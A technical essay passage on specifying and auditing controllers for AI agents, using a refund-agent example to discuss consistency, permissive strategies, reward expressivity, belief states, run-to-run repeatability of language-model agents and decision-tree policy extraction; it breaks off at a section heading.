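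Adding a demand to a specification never enlarges the set of controllers that satisfy it, so the longer specification entails at least as much as the shorter one. If no controller satisfies the specification, it entails every requirement along with its opposite, because the empty set is a subset of every set. A contradictory specification therefore entails "never pay the wrong account", so an engineer has to test for consistency before checking whether a specification entails a requirement.

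### Three demands on the refund agent

Suppose the shop makes three demands:

- The agent never pays from U.
- The agent always pays a refund, meaning that every case ends in a payment with probability 1.
- The agent makes at most three checks per case.

A payment to the wrong account counts as a payment here. Any two of the demands are compatible.

| Demands kept | A controller that meets both |
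|---|---|
| Never pay from U; always pay | Check until answered, then pay |
| Always pay; at most three checks | Pay at once |
| Never pay from U; at most three checks | Check up to three times, then pay or escalate |

No controller meets all three. To see why, imagine that each customer settles in advance whether to answer a first, a second and a third check. With probability $0.1^3$ the customer will answer none of them. However the agent uses its three checks on such a customer, the case never gets to C, and the agent cannot pay without paying from U. So under the other two demands

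$$P(\text{payment}) \le 1 - 0.1^3 = 0.999.$$

This argument holds however the controller picks its actions, whether it is memoryless, remembers the whole history or chooses at random. Neither more memory nor more training would therefore help.

If the shop lowers "always" to "with probability at least 0.999", the specification becomes consistent, because the three-check plan achieves exactly that figure. At 0.9991 it would be inconsistent again. At 0.999 the specification also implies two requirements that nobody wrote down, which are that the agent must check again after the first and second silences and must pay every customer who answers. The only open choice is whether to escalate or leave the case alone after a third silence.

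Lowering the required probability to 0.99 may leave more open than the shop wants. The agent could stop after two checks, but it could also make three and then escalate 0.9% of the customers who had confirmed their details, since $0.999 \times 0.991$ is just over 0.99. The specification allows this because a probability alone doesn't restrict which customers may go unpaid.

Consistency also depends on what $\mathcal{K}$ contains. A memoryless policy that checks from U with probability $q$ makes a fourth check with probability $0.001q^4$. It respects the limit only if $q = 0$, in which case it never reaches C and never pays. The relaxed demands are therefore consistent if $\mathcal{K}$ includes controllers that can count to three, but not if it contains only memoryless policies over U and C.

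The shop could drop a different demand. If the agent may pay after a third message goes unanswered, it issues a payment for every customer, and one payment in 20,000 ($0.001 \times 0.05$) goes to the wrong account. If the shop drops the limit on checks, one customer in 1,000 receives a fourth message. The proof shows that the shop must drop one of its demands, but not which one.

### Leaving choices open state by state

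A designer can specify a set of controllers one state at a time. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) defines a multi-strategy, or permissive strategy, which in its simplest form is a function $\theta$ that gives each state a non-empty set of allowed actions. A controller complies with $\theta$ if it takes only allowed actions. $\theta$ is sound for a property if every compliant controller has that property, which means that $\theta$ entails the property.

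For the refund agent, let $\theta(U) = \{\text{check}, \text{escalate}\}$ and $\theta(C) = \{\text{pay}, \text{escalate}\}$. Four deterministic memoryless policies comply with this strategy. It is sound for "never pay the wrong account" and for "end in R or E with probability 1", because a case can stay open forever only if the silences never end.

The open choices let a controller adapt while it is running. If the payment system goes down, the refund agent can escalate from C without anyone computing a new policy. In an example from Dräger and colleagues, a robot moving among four locations must reach its destination within five moves on average, while a second robot may get in its way. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average and going east first takes 5, so a sound permissive strategy can allow both. It forbids only a move north at one later location. If the limit rises to 16 moves,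 that move becomes acceptable too.

To compare permissive strategies, the designer assigns each action a penalty for being forbidden and looks for the sound strategy with the smallest total penalty. If every penalty is 1, the refund strategy above has a total of 1, because it forbids only paying from U. Deciding whether some sound strategy stays under a given total is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Dräger and colleagues use an optimization method that finds increasingly permissive strategies as it runs, so a designer can stop it early and still have a sound one.

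Some sets of controllers do not have this state-by-state form. Suppose the refund agent may also wait in C, and the shop demands only that it pay eventually, after any finite number of days. A permissive strategy that allows waiting also accepts a controller that waits forever, while one that forbids waiting excludes every controller that waits before paying. If a strategy must fix one allowed set for each state, there are only finitely many strategies to compare, so if any are sound, one of those has the smallest penalty. Dräger and colleagues use a loop of this kind to show that such a best strategy may not exist when strategies can choose their allowed sets at random. Withdrawing the option to wait with any probability above zero is enough to guarantee payment. The designer can therefore make the penalty as close to zero as they like, but cannot reach zero, because a strategy that never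 withdraws the option to wait does not guarantee payment.

A separate difficulty arises when choices in different states are linked. Suppose the agent can contact customers by email or by phone, and the shop accepts either, as long as new and returning customers are contacted through the same channel. Two policies are acceptable, "email both" and "phone both". A permissive strategy that accepts these two must allow both channels for both kinds of customer, so it also accepts the two policies that email one kind and phone the other.

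### Whole plans as the unit of compliance

The philosopher Kit Fine runs into the same difficulty in the third part of a paper on the logic of commands. Fine imagines giving a robot information and instructions, and wants a standard form from which the robot can work out what to do. One could try to define compliance separately for each situation, but Fine gives a pair of commands that this approach cannot tell apart:

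- Take an umbrella if it rains and a parasol if it is sunny, or else wear a coat if it rains and a hat if it is sunny.
- Take an umbrella if it rains and wear a hat if it is sunny, or else wear a coat if it rains and take a parasol if it is sunny.

In rain both commands permit the umbrella or the coat, and in sun both permit the parasol or the hat. Yet someone preparing for the day would need to pack differently for each command. Fine concludes that a whole plan, rather than a single action, complies with or violates a conditional command. A plan here is a function that gives an action for every situation. The shop's demand for equal treatment is likewise a set of two whole policies. An auditor who reads one case at a time cannot catch a violation, because emailing a new customer and phoning a returning one are each acceptable alone.

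Fine treats a plan with open choices as a disjunction of definite plans. "Do $a$ or $b$ in situation $s$, and $c$ or $d$ in situation $t$" stands for four plans, just as the refund agent's permissive strategy stands for four policies. If a plan gives no instruction for a situation, Fine completes it with the null action, doing nothing. A shop might prefer "escalate" as the default, so that a customer who reports a closed account is not left without a reply.

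Whether two rules contradict each other can also depend on how strictly one reads "if". Take the rules "if the details are unconfirmed, check with the customer" and "if the details are unconfirmed and the customer has asked for no more messages, escalate". Read strictly, they require both checking and escalating for a customer who meets both conditions, and no controller satisfies them. Fine's model case is a looser reading, on which "if it rains, take an umbrella" applies only when nothing, such as a strong wind, weighs against it. The two customer rules are then consistent, because the customer's request weighs against checking. But Fine adds that one usually can't list in advance the circumstances in which a rule applies, and an automatic consistency check needs such a list.

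Allan Gibbard's theory of moral language applies the non-empty-set test to people. Gibbard holds that to think one ought to do something is, roughly, to plan to do it. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2006), he calls a set of beliefs and plans inconsistent if no complete contingency plan for living, combined with a complete way the world might be, fits all of them. Some plans conflict because nobody can carry them all out, such as plans to be in Berkeley and on top of Mount Kenya on the same day. Gibbard's definition also covers conflicting plans for situations the planner will never face, such as being Brutus on the Ides of March, where that explanation doesn't apply. In the refund example, the table corresponds to the way the world might be. The shop's three demands conflict only because customers may stay silent, and they would be compatible if everyone answered by the third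 check.

Complete plans can record permissions, which a plain set of controllers cannot. Suppose one manager says that the agent may escalate after a single silence. This excludes no controller, since an agent that never escalates early doesn't break a permission. If another manager says that the agent must not escalate before the third silence, a controller can satisfy both instructions even though the managers disagree.

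Stovall, in *Understanding What We Ought and Shall Do*, develops a version of Gibbard's theory in which a complete plan also records the attitude behind each choice. A planner chooses an action single-mindedly if they reject every incompatible alternative, and indifferently if they could have picked an alternative without changing any single-minded choice. Permission to escalate excludes every plan that single-mindedly avoids escalating, whereas the prohibition accepts only those plans, so no plan satisfies both and the managers' conflict becomes visible. Stovall uses this distinction to answer Mark Schroeder and James Dreier, who objected that Gibbard could not separate "not required to check" from "required not to check". Landrum, who applies Gibbard's theory to disagreements that aren't about facts, describes a complete plan as a function from situations to sets of options, which is the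 form of a permissive strategy. A specification that includes permissions is thus better understood as a set of permissive strategies than as a set of controllers.

### Agents without complete plans

Real agents have no complete plans. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes people as working with partial plans, which suit their limited resources, raise questions about means and rule out some of the answers. Morton argues in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment* that completing a partial plan is also harder than it sounds. Gibbard's principle is that a person is committed to a claim if they would accept it in every complete state of mind they could reach without changing their mind. This is the entailment test applied to states of mind instead of controllers.

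Morton considers someone who has no view about Canada's next prime minister and knows it. If this person adds a view and keeps every existing belief, they will hold a view while believing that they hold none. Dropping that belief counts as a change of mind. If Gibbard allows such odd completions, there are so many that the claims he wants to derive will fail in some of them. Morton also observes that many plans exist because the planner is limited, so a less limited agent would plan differently. For instance, the refund agent checks with customers only because it can't see whether their details are right.

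These are serious problems for a theory of what people are committed to, but a specification has to meet weaker requirements. It is consistent if at least one completion is acceptable, and it entails whatever holds in every acceptable completion. Neither test requires a unique completion or an agent that has one in mind. The many ways of completing a partial plan are the choices that the specification leaves open.

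Morton's point about limits does apply to the choice of $\mathcal{K}$. Suppose the shop demands that the agent never contact the customer, never pay the wrong account, and pay in at least 95% of cases. A controller that could see the hidden state could meet these demands by paying when the details are right and escalating when they are wrong. The real agent cannot tell these cases apart, so it can avoid paying the wrong account only by never paying. An analyst who includes controllers that see the hidden state in $\mathcal{K}$ will call these demands consistent even though no agent in the shop can meet them.

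### Reward functions as specifications

Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning usually specify behavior with a reward function. The reward hypothesis holds that maximizing the expected sum of one numerical signal can express everything people mean by goals and purposes. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that the hypothesis is false for standard reward functions if a goal can be a set of acceptable policies.

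A Markov reward depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier states or actions. The value of a policy is the expected total reward from the starting state, with later rewards usually given less weight. In Abel and colleagues' main definition, a reward captures a set of deterministic policies if all of them share the highest value and every other policy has a lower value.

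Their central counterexample has two states and two actions, and accepts only the policies that act differently in the two states. The shop's demand for equal treatment has the same structure and makes the proof short. Suppose half the customers are new and half are returning. Let $n_e$ and $n_p$ be the rewards for emailing and phoning a new customer, and $r_e$ and $r_p$ those for a returning one. Writing the new customer's channel first, the four policies satisfy

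$$V_{ee} + V_{pp} = \tfrac{1}{2}(n_e + r_e + n_p + r_p) = V_{ep} + V_{pe}.$$

If "email both" and "phone both" share the highest value $v$, the left side is $2v$. Neither mixed policy can have a value above $v$, so both must have value $v$. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. A reward that depended on the whole history of a case wouldn't help, because each case involves only one customer.

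A reward can leave open only what a permissive strategy can. A policy is optimal from the start exactly when it takes an optimal action in every state it reaches, so the optimal policies are always those that comply with some permissive strategy in those states. Conversely, a reward of 0 for each allowed action and −1 for each forbidden one captures any permissive strategy, except for choices in states that the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) restates another counterexample from Abel and colleagues that depends on such choices. Two policies that differ only in an unreachable state have the same value, so no reward can favor one of them.

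Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker definition, in which the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Under this definition, a reward can express a demand such as "email at least one of the two groups". A reward of 1 per email gives the three acceptable policies values of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and gives "phone both" a value of 0. A reward still can't express equal treatment, because $V_{ee} + V_{pp} = V_{ep} + V_{pe}$, so $V_{ee}$ and $V_{pp}$ cannot both exceed $V_{ep}$ and $V_{pe}$.

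In nearly every setting they tested, Abel and colleagues found sets of acceptable policies that no reward matched. They drew 200 random sets for each setting of several small environments, most with four states and three actions. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but the problem includes the list of acceptable policies, which may be very long. Some sets have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will run in may be unable to write one that works.

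Using a reward with several components removes part of the limitation. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some such reward characterizes it, though the paper gives no algorithm for checking its conditions. Two components are enough to specify equal treatment. One gives +1 for emailing a new customer and −1 for emailing a returning one, the other reverses the signs, and the shop accepts a policy only if neither expected total is below zero. "Email both" and "phone both" score zero on each component, while emailing one group and phoning the other scores below zero on one. A policy that tosses a coin for every customer also scores zero on both because it gives the two groups the same odds, but half the time a new customer and a returning one will still hear from the shop through different channels.

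## Is a deployed agent a map from states to actions?

Permissive strategies and reward functions sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so they apply to a deployed agent only if the agent has a policy. In one sense it always does. If a language-model agent's parameters and code stay fixed, the same history gives each action the same probability, so the agent is a map from histories to probabilities over actions. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, use this fact to turn the agent's situation into an MDP. They treat the whole history $h_t$ as the state, and each step just lengthens it:

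$$h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

The Markov assumption then holds automatically, because the state leaves out nothing that the agent has seen or done.

This map is of little use as a specification because a history seldom occurs twice. Customers confirm their details in different words, and even a different case number or date makes two histories distinct. If a reply can take a thousand forms, three exchanges can produce a billion histories. In a log without repeated histories, any sequence of choices fits the policy that assigns each history the action that followed it. So we can't use the log to refute the claim that the agent follows a policy on histories, even if the agent paid half of the unconfirmed cases and escalated the other half for no visible reason. A table compiled from last month's log would also contain none of this month's cases.

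A useful policy has to group histories, so that an auditor can infer something about the agent's choice in one case from its choice in another. The refund table groups them into U and C. Whether an agent follows that grouping depends on the software that connects the history to the model.

### Prompt builder, model and parser

A language-model agent gets from a history to an action in three steps. A prompt builder $\phi$ turns the history into text. The model then produces an output $y$ with probability $q(y \mid \phi(h))$, and a parser $\rho$ reads an action off the output. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, combine the three into a single policy. In simplified notation, it is:

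$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_{y \,:\, \rho(y) = a} q(y \mid \phi(h)).$$

The probability of an action is thus the total probability of the outputs that the parser reads as that action. For example, "ACTION: check" and "I'll ask the customer first. ACTION: check" both count toward the probability of checking. Asking the model to reason step by step or giving it a scratchpad changes $\phi$ or $\rho$, but Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that the result is still a map from histories to action probabilities.

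Three conditions together make this a memoryless policy over U and C:

- The prompt builder produces the same text for all histories that end in the same state.
- The model's output probabilities depend on that text and nothing else.
- The parser's reading depends on the output and nothing else.

An engineer can check the first and third conditions by reading code. The second concerns a service that usually belongs to another company.

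A typical agent doesn't meet the first condition. Its prompt builder adds every message to a transcript, so the prompt after a third silence differs from the prompt after the first. That is fine if the shop wants the three-check plan, which has to tell those cases apart. A prompt such as "The customer has not confirmed. Reply with check, pay or escalate" meets the condition if nothing else in it varies. But the builder has to get the state from somewhere, perhaps a field in the shop's database. If that field is sometimes wrong, the policy is memoryless over the field's values, not over the true states.

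An agent can also be memoryless without meeting the first condition if the model happens to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in, say, the case number, though only testing can show whether it does.

### What breaks the map

Context windows are finite, so in long cases the prompt builder drops or summarizes old messages. If it keeps only the last two exchanges, the prompt contains two unanswered checks after both the second silence and the third. The model gets the same text both times, so training cannot make the agent check after the second silence and escalate after the third. The agent still has a policy on histories, but it can no longer follow the three-check plan.

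Stored notes have the opposite effect because they bring in information from outside the case. If the refund agent writes "customers rarely answer on Sundays" in a file that it reads in later cases, it may treat two cases with identical messages differently. An analyst can still describe the agent as a map from states to actions by counting the file as part of its memory. The policy then needs an entry for every possible version of the file, and a table compiled before the agent wrote the note may no longer describe the agent.

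Random sampling is compatible with a map from states to actions, because $\pi$ can assign probabilities to actions. Developers who want a deterministic policy can set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model pick its most likely next word. Even then, identical requests may get different answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives several causes, including rounding errors that depend on the order of calculations and batch sizes that vary with server load. Other people's requests are therefore a hidden input to the refund agent. The analyst can treat this input as noise and include it in the probabilities, but those probabilities may differ between busy and quiet periods.

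Retries change the action probabilities. When the parser can't read an output, Chattopadhayay and Halder's agent asks the model once more, and if that output is also unreadable, it takes a default action. Suppose that in state U the refund model writes "check" with probability 0.90, "pay" with probability 0.05, and something unreadable with probability 0.05. If the retry uses the same prompt and settings, and the default is to escalate, the agent checks with probability $0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.945$ and pays with probability 0.0525. It escalates with probability $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, although the model never writes "escalate". The agent is still a fixed map from states to action probabilities. But if the builder leaves the unreadable output in the transcript, later choices may depend on it, so the state has to record the failure.

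A model update replaces the map. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so the shop can get a new policy without changing its own code. A policy table therefore needs a version label that covers the prompt builder, the model and the parser. An agent that keeps learning would need a new label after every case.

Other agents change the results of a deployed agent's actions without changing its map from states to actions. If customers start using assistants that confirm any account details within seconds, the refund agent behaves as before, but the table's 0.9 chance of an answer is out of date and a payment from C may go to the wrong account. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that a model of a setting with other agents must include probabilities over those agents' policies as well as over the state.

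### The value of one bit of memory

When a prompt builder hides information, the loss can be large even in a tiny problem. Suppose the refund agent sees only a case form that looks the same in U and C, and that a further check in C is possible but changes nothing. A memoryless agent then gets the same prompt at every step. Leaving escalation aside, all it can do is pay with some fixed probability $p$ and otherwise check. Let $w$ be the probability that a case in U ends with a payment to the wrong account. Then

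$$w = 0.05p + (1-p) \times 0.1\,w, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{0.05p}{0.9 + 0.1p}.$$

The first term is the risk of paying immediately, and the second is the risk after a check that gets no answer. Once a check gets an answer, any payment is safe. The agent pays with probability $p$ at every step, so it takes $1/p$ steps on average.

| Controller | Wrong payments | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
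| Memoryless, $p = 1$ | 5% | 1 |
| Memoryless, $p = 0.5$ | 2.6% | 2 |
| Memoryless, $p = 0.1$ | 0.55% | 10 |
| Memoryless, $p = 0.01$ | 0.055% | 100 |
| One bit: "Have I checked?" | 0.5% | 2 |
| One bit: "Has the customer answered?" | 0 | 2.1 |

A memoryless agent that doesn't randomize either pays at once or never pays. Kaelbling and colleagues observe that randomness helps such agents because it stops them from getting trapped in loops. Here it improves accuracy but wastes time, since most of the nine checks at $p = 0.1$ go to customers who have already answered.

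An agent with one bit of memory does much better. If the bit records only whether the agent has checked, it can check once and then pay. It never learns whether the customer answered, but it pays the wrong account in only $0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%$ of cases, slightly fewer than the ten-step agent. If a separate program sets the bit when an answer arrives, the agent can check until the bit is set and then pay. It then makes no wrong payments and takes $10/9 + 1 \approx 2.1$ steps on average.

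An agent whose prompt showed the latest message wouldn't need the second kind of bit, because it could pay as soon as it saw the answer. But it would need the bit if another message, such as "thank you", could arrive between the answer and the payment.

Both one-bit agents are finite-state controllers. The textbook chapter *Controller Abstractions* defines such a controller by two sets of probabilities. In the notation of $g$ and $u$, the controller picks action $a$ with probability $g(a \mid m)$ when its memory value is $m$, and after observation $o$ it moves to memory value $m'$ with probability $u(m' \mid m, a, o)$. To evaluate it, one writes a linear equation for each pair of a memory value and a state. If $N$ is the expected number of steps left, the second one-bit agent gives

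$$N(\text{waiting}, U) = 1 + 0.9\,N(\text{answered}, C) + 0.1\,N(\text{waiting}, U), \qquad N(\text{answered}, C) = 1,$$

and the solution is $N(\text{waiting}, U) = 19/9$, the 2.1 steps in the table.

More memory doesn't always help a controller. The chapter gives the example of a caregiver who can tell whether a baby is crying but not whether it is hungry. It computes the best controller for each number of memory values. With one value, the best controller ignores the baby forever. With two, it ignores the baby until it cries, feeds it, and goes back to ignoring it. Adding a third value leaves this policy essentially unchanged.

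A language model with a limited context window and no other memory is technically also a finite-state controller. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) and a window of 100,000 tokens has up to $10^{500{,}000}$ possible window contents. That is too many to list, so the problem of grouping histories remains.

### Beliefs

If the agent has a POMDP model of its environment, there is an exact answer to how much of the history it needs. It needs its belief, which gives the probability of each hidden state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns belief $b$ into a new belief $b'$:

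$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o) \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor $O$ gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For the agent that checks once and sees no reply, the observation carries no information, so only the sum changes its belief, from certainty of U to probability 0.9 for C and 0.1 for U.

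Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate beliefs with the Tiger problem. A tiger waits behind one of two doors, and a reward lies behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 and opening the tiger's door costs 100. The agent may also listen, which costs 1 and reveals the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. It starts with probability 0.5 for each side. Hearing the tiger on the left raises the probability of "left" to 0.85, and hearing it there again raises it to

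$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97.$$

If the second sound comes from the right instead, the belief goes back to 0.5.

When the tiger is on the left with probability $b$, opening the right-hand door has an expected immediate reward of $10b - 100(1 - b) = 110b - 100$. This is $-6.5$ at $b = 0.85$, which is worse than listening again, but about $+6.7$ at $b = 0.97$. The most likely state is "left" at both beliefs, so an agent that tracked only the most likely state could not choose well. The best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

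The agent can follow this policy without calculating beliefs. It only needs to track how many more times it has heard left than right, from $-2$ to $2$, so a finite-state controller with five memory values is enough. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a difference of five, and so eleven memory values. Kaelbling and colleagues know of no general bound on the size of the best such controller in terms of the size of the problem.

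Different histories can produce the same belief, so a belief contains less information than a full transcript, but it keeps all the information about the hidden state. In the Tiger problem, the histories "left" and "left, right, left" both lead to a belief of 0.85. The highest expected reward from then on depends only on the belief, so the agent has no reason to act differently after the longer history.

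### Same belief, same action

Chattopadhayay and Halder turn this into a test of consistency. If $b(h)$ is the belief that history $h$ supports, an agent passes the test if

$$b(h) = b(h') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid h) = \pi(a \mid h') \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

One argument is that language models generally don't choose actions based only on a belief about the state. Histories that support the same belief usually produce different prompts, and a model's output probabilities generally change with the prompt, whether or not the difference matters. A standard agent also has no component that carries probabilities from one step to the next, so the model has to reconstruct the belief from the text at every call. This argument shows that nothing in the design guarantees the same behavior for the same belief, but experiments are needed to measure how much the behavior varies.

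Several experiments bear on this question by changing the order of the evidence, which shouldn't affect a belief when the hidden facts stay fixed and each item's reliability doesn't depend on its position. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports an experiment that put the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of otherwise neutral items. Four of the model versions changed their stated belief more when the evidence came first. In the simulated court cases in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the probability of conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, and order still mattered even when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), language models that received the same observations in different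 orders could reach different estimates, while a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, always reached the same one.

These experiments measured beliefs and judgments, not the actions of agents with tools, and an agent with a slightly wrong belief may still act correctly. With one step left in the Tiger problem, for example, listening is best at every belief between 0.1 and 0.9. *Sparsity Is Necessary* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with the largest gap, over all histories, between the agent's approximate belief and the true one. A designer can then ask how large a gap the task tolerates.

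An agent can also fail the test for good reasons. Under the three-check refund plan, the case is believed with certainty to be in U after each silence, but the agent checks again after the first two silences and escalates after the third. The plan fails because applying the shop's limit on messages requires knowing how many checks have been made, which a belief over U and C doesn't record. The plan passes once the state includes that number. An agent that uses irrelevant details of the history to choose between two equally good actions also fails the test, but its performance doesn't suffer.

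Chattopadhayay and Halder address this by hiding the history from the model. A separate program, the Belief-State Engine, applies the Bayes update after every observation. The prompt contains a fixed description of the task and the current probability of each state, but no record of past actions and observations. Histories that lead to the same belief therefore produce the same prompt, so the agent passes the test by construction, apart from variation on the provider's side. The agent then follows a memoryless policy whose states are beliefs. That policy may still be poor, because the model may respond badly to a correct belief.

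They tried the remedy on the Tiger problem with gpt-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In 40 games, the agent with the engine succeeded 95% of the time and listened 1.45 times on average. Two other agents, one that saw only the latest observation and one that described its own belief in words, both opened a door on their first turn without ever listening, and both succeeded 80% of the time. When the engine ignored all observations, so that the displayed belief stayed at 50–50, the agent was still listening when time ran out in 23 of 25 games. The displayed probabilities therefore influenced its choices.

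However, the evidence for the remedy is weak. A second run of the standard setup, with 25 games, had a success rate of only 84%. Deployed agents usually see the full transcript, but neither of the other agents did, so the comparison doesn't show that hiding the transcript helps. Chattopadhayay and Halder also planned to measure how differently each agent acts after histories that lead to the same belief, but the Tiger games produced no suitable pairs of histories.

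The engine also needs a known model. In the Tiger problem, the rules supply $T$ and $O$. The refund shop would have to estimate how often customers answer, and it would need code to sort each free-text reply into one of a fixed list of observations. If a reply has probability zero under the model, as "my account is closed" would, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero. The engine then logs the event as an anomaly and continues from a preset belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong.

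*PABU* (2026) describes an alternative for environments without a known model. A language model learns to write a short summary of its progress after each step and to choose its next action from that summary instead of the growing transcript. The summary can leave out irrelevant wording, but two histories that lead to the same belief may still produce different summaries.

### How repeatable are current models?

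A less demanding test is whether an agent behaves in the same way when it faces the same task again, or the same task in other words. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. One of their two benchmarks simulates customer service, including refunds. If an agent succeeds in a share $r$ of its runs on a task, its consistency score for the task is

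$$(2r - 1)^2,$$

which is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 for one that succeeds four times out of five. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

The models chose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but the order varied more. An auditor who only counts actions would miss the difference between "check, pay" and "pay, check", even though only the first obeys the rule never to pay from U. Models also differed widely in how much rewording the instructions affected their success.

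Newer models are much more consistent on short tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every variant correctly on every repeat. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, so a text-only refund agent might do better.

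Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found even less variation in a single risky choice. A model could take a sure payment of between 5 and 15 game tokens or a 50% chance of 20. They offered each choice 50 times and estimated the sure payment that the model treated as equal to the gamble. Across repeats, the standard deviation of this estimate was at most 0.034 game tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. They also tried 37 rewrites of the prompt and 31 added sentences that shouldn't matter. With the most extreme fifth of the results excluded, the estimate moved by at most 0.004 for the first three models and by about 0.9 for Claude Opus 5.

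Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the newer models' stability to calculating expected values, which makes the wording irrelevant. A refund case has no such formula and involves many decisions in a row. Even if two runs agree with probability 0.99 at each of thirty decisions, they agree on all thirty only 74% of the time. Stable answers to single questions are therefore compatible with the variation that Rabanser and colleagues found in longer tasks, though the newest models they tested were also somewhat older.

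Abichandani and colleagues measure this accumulated variation directly. They start two independent runs from the same history and add up the disagreements, giving later ones less weight:

$$D(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, d(a_t, a'_t)\right].$$

Here $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the actions of the two runs at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The distance $d$ is 0 for equivalent actions, 1 for contradictory ones and 0.5 for unclear cases. Suppose a refund agent escalates an unconfirmed case 90% of the time and pays it 10% of the time. Two runs then differ with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, so $D = 0.18$ if paying and escalating count as contradictory. This agent is consistent in that it always gives the same probabilities, even though its runs sometimes disagree.

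Training can reduce the disagreement. Abichandani and colleagues used a learned estimate of $D$ as a reward signal for Qwen models on two tool-use benchmarks. Variation in the agents' progress between runs fell in seven of eight settings, by as much as 50.5%, and final task progress improved in all eight. But $D$ doesn't depend on whether the actions are right. An agent that immediately pays every unconfirmed case has a perfect score of zero, even though some of its payments go to the wrong account.

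## Can an explicit controller be recovered from a trained network?

Training can make an agent more repeatable, but it doesn't produce a table or plan that an auditor could read. A neural network's policy is spread over thousands or billions of numerical parameters. To get something readable, researchers build an explicit copy. They run the network, record its input and its action at each step, fit a decision tree or a state machine to the records, and measure how far the copy departs from the original. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of a test set $D$ of inputs on which the copy $\hat\pi$ and the network $\pi$ choose the same action:

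$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(x) = \pi(x)].$$

### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a ball is to the left of a paddle, and each leaf holds an action. If a tree is fitted to copy the network using only records of the network's own runs, one small mistake can take it into situations that the network always avoided and the records don't cover. An older algorithm, DAGGER, addresses this by running the copy, adding to the records what the network would have done in each state the copy reached, fitting a new copy and repeating.

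Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, keep this loop in their algorithm VIPER but make it concentrate on states where a mistake is expensive. VIPER samples each recorded state in proportion to

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected total reward if the network acts from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s, a)$ is the same total if the agent first takes action $a$. The difference is the cost of the worst possible action in $s$. Suppose checks are free, a refund to the wrong account costs the shop 100 dollars and an escalation costs 2. The worst action in U is to pay, which costs 5 dollars on average, and the worst action in C is to escalate, which costs 2. VIPER would then give each record of U two and a half times the weight of a record of C.

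Bastani and colleagues construct a small MDP to show why the weights matter. An algorithm that only counts agreements with the best policy would choose a policy that always moves left, which agrees at every step but one and earns nothing. It would choose this over a policy that always moves right, which earns almost the full reward despite disagreeing at every step but one.

On the video game Pong, VIPER took seven numbers describing the ball and paddle as input and produced a tree with 769 nodes that scored a perfect 21. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly less than the network it was extracted from (4,014 against 4,189). *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the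 best possible trade-off between size and performance. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, observe that extracted trees are often too large for people to understand reliably, and study pruning as a remedy.

### State machines from networks with memory

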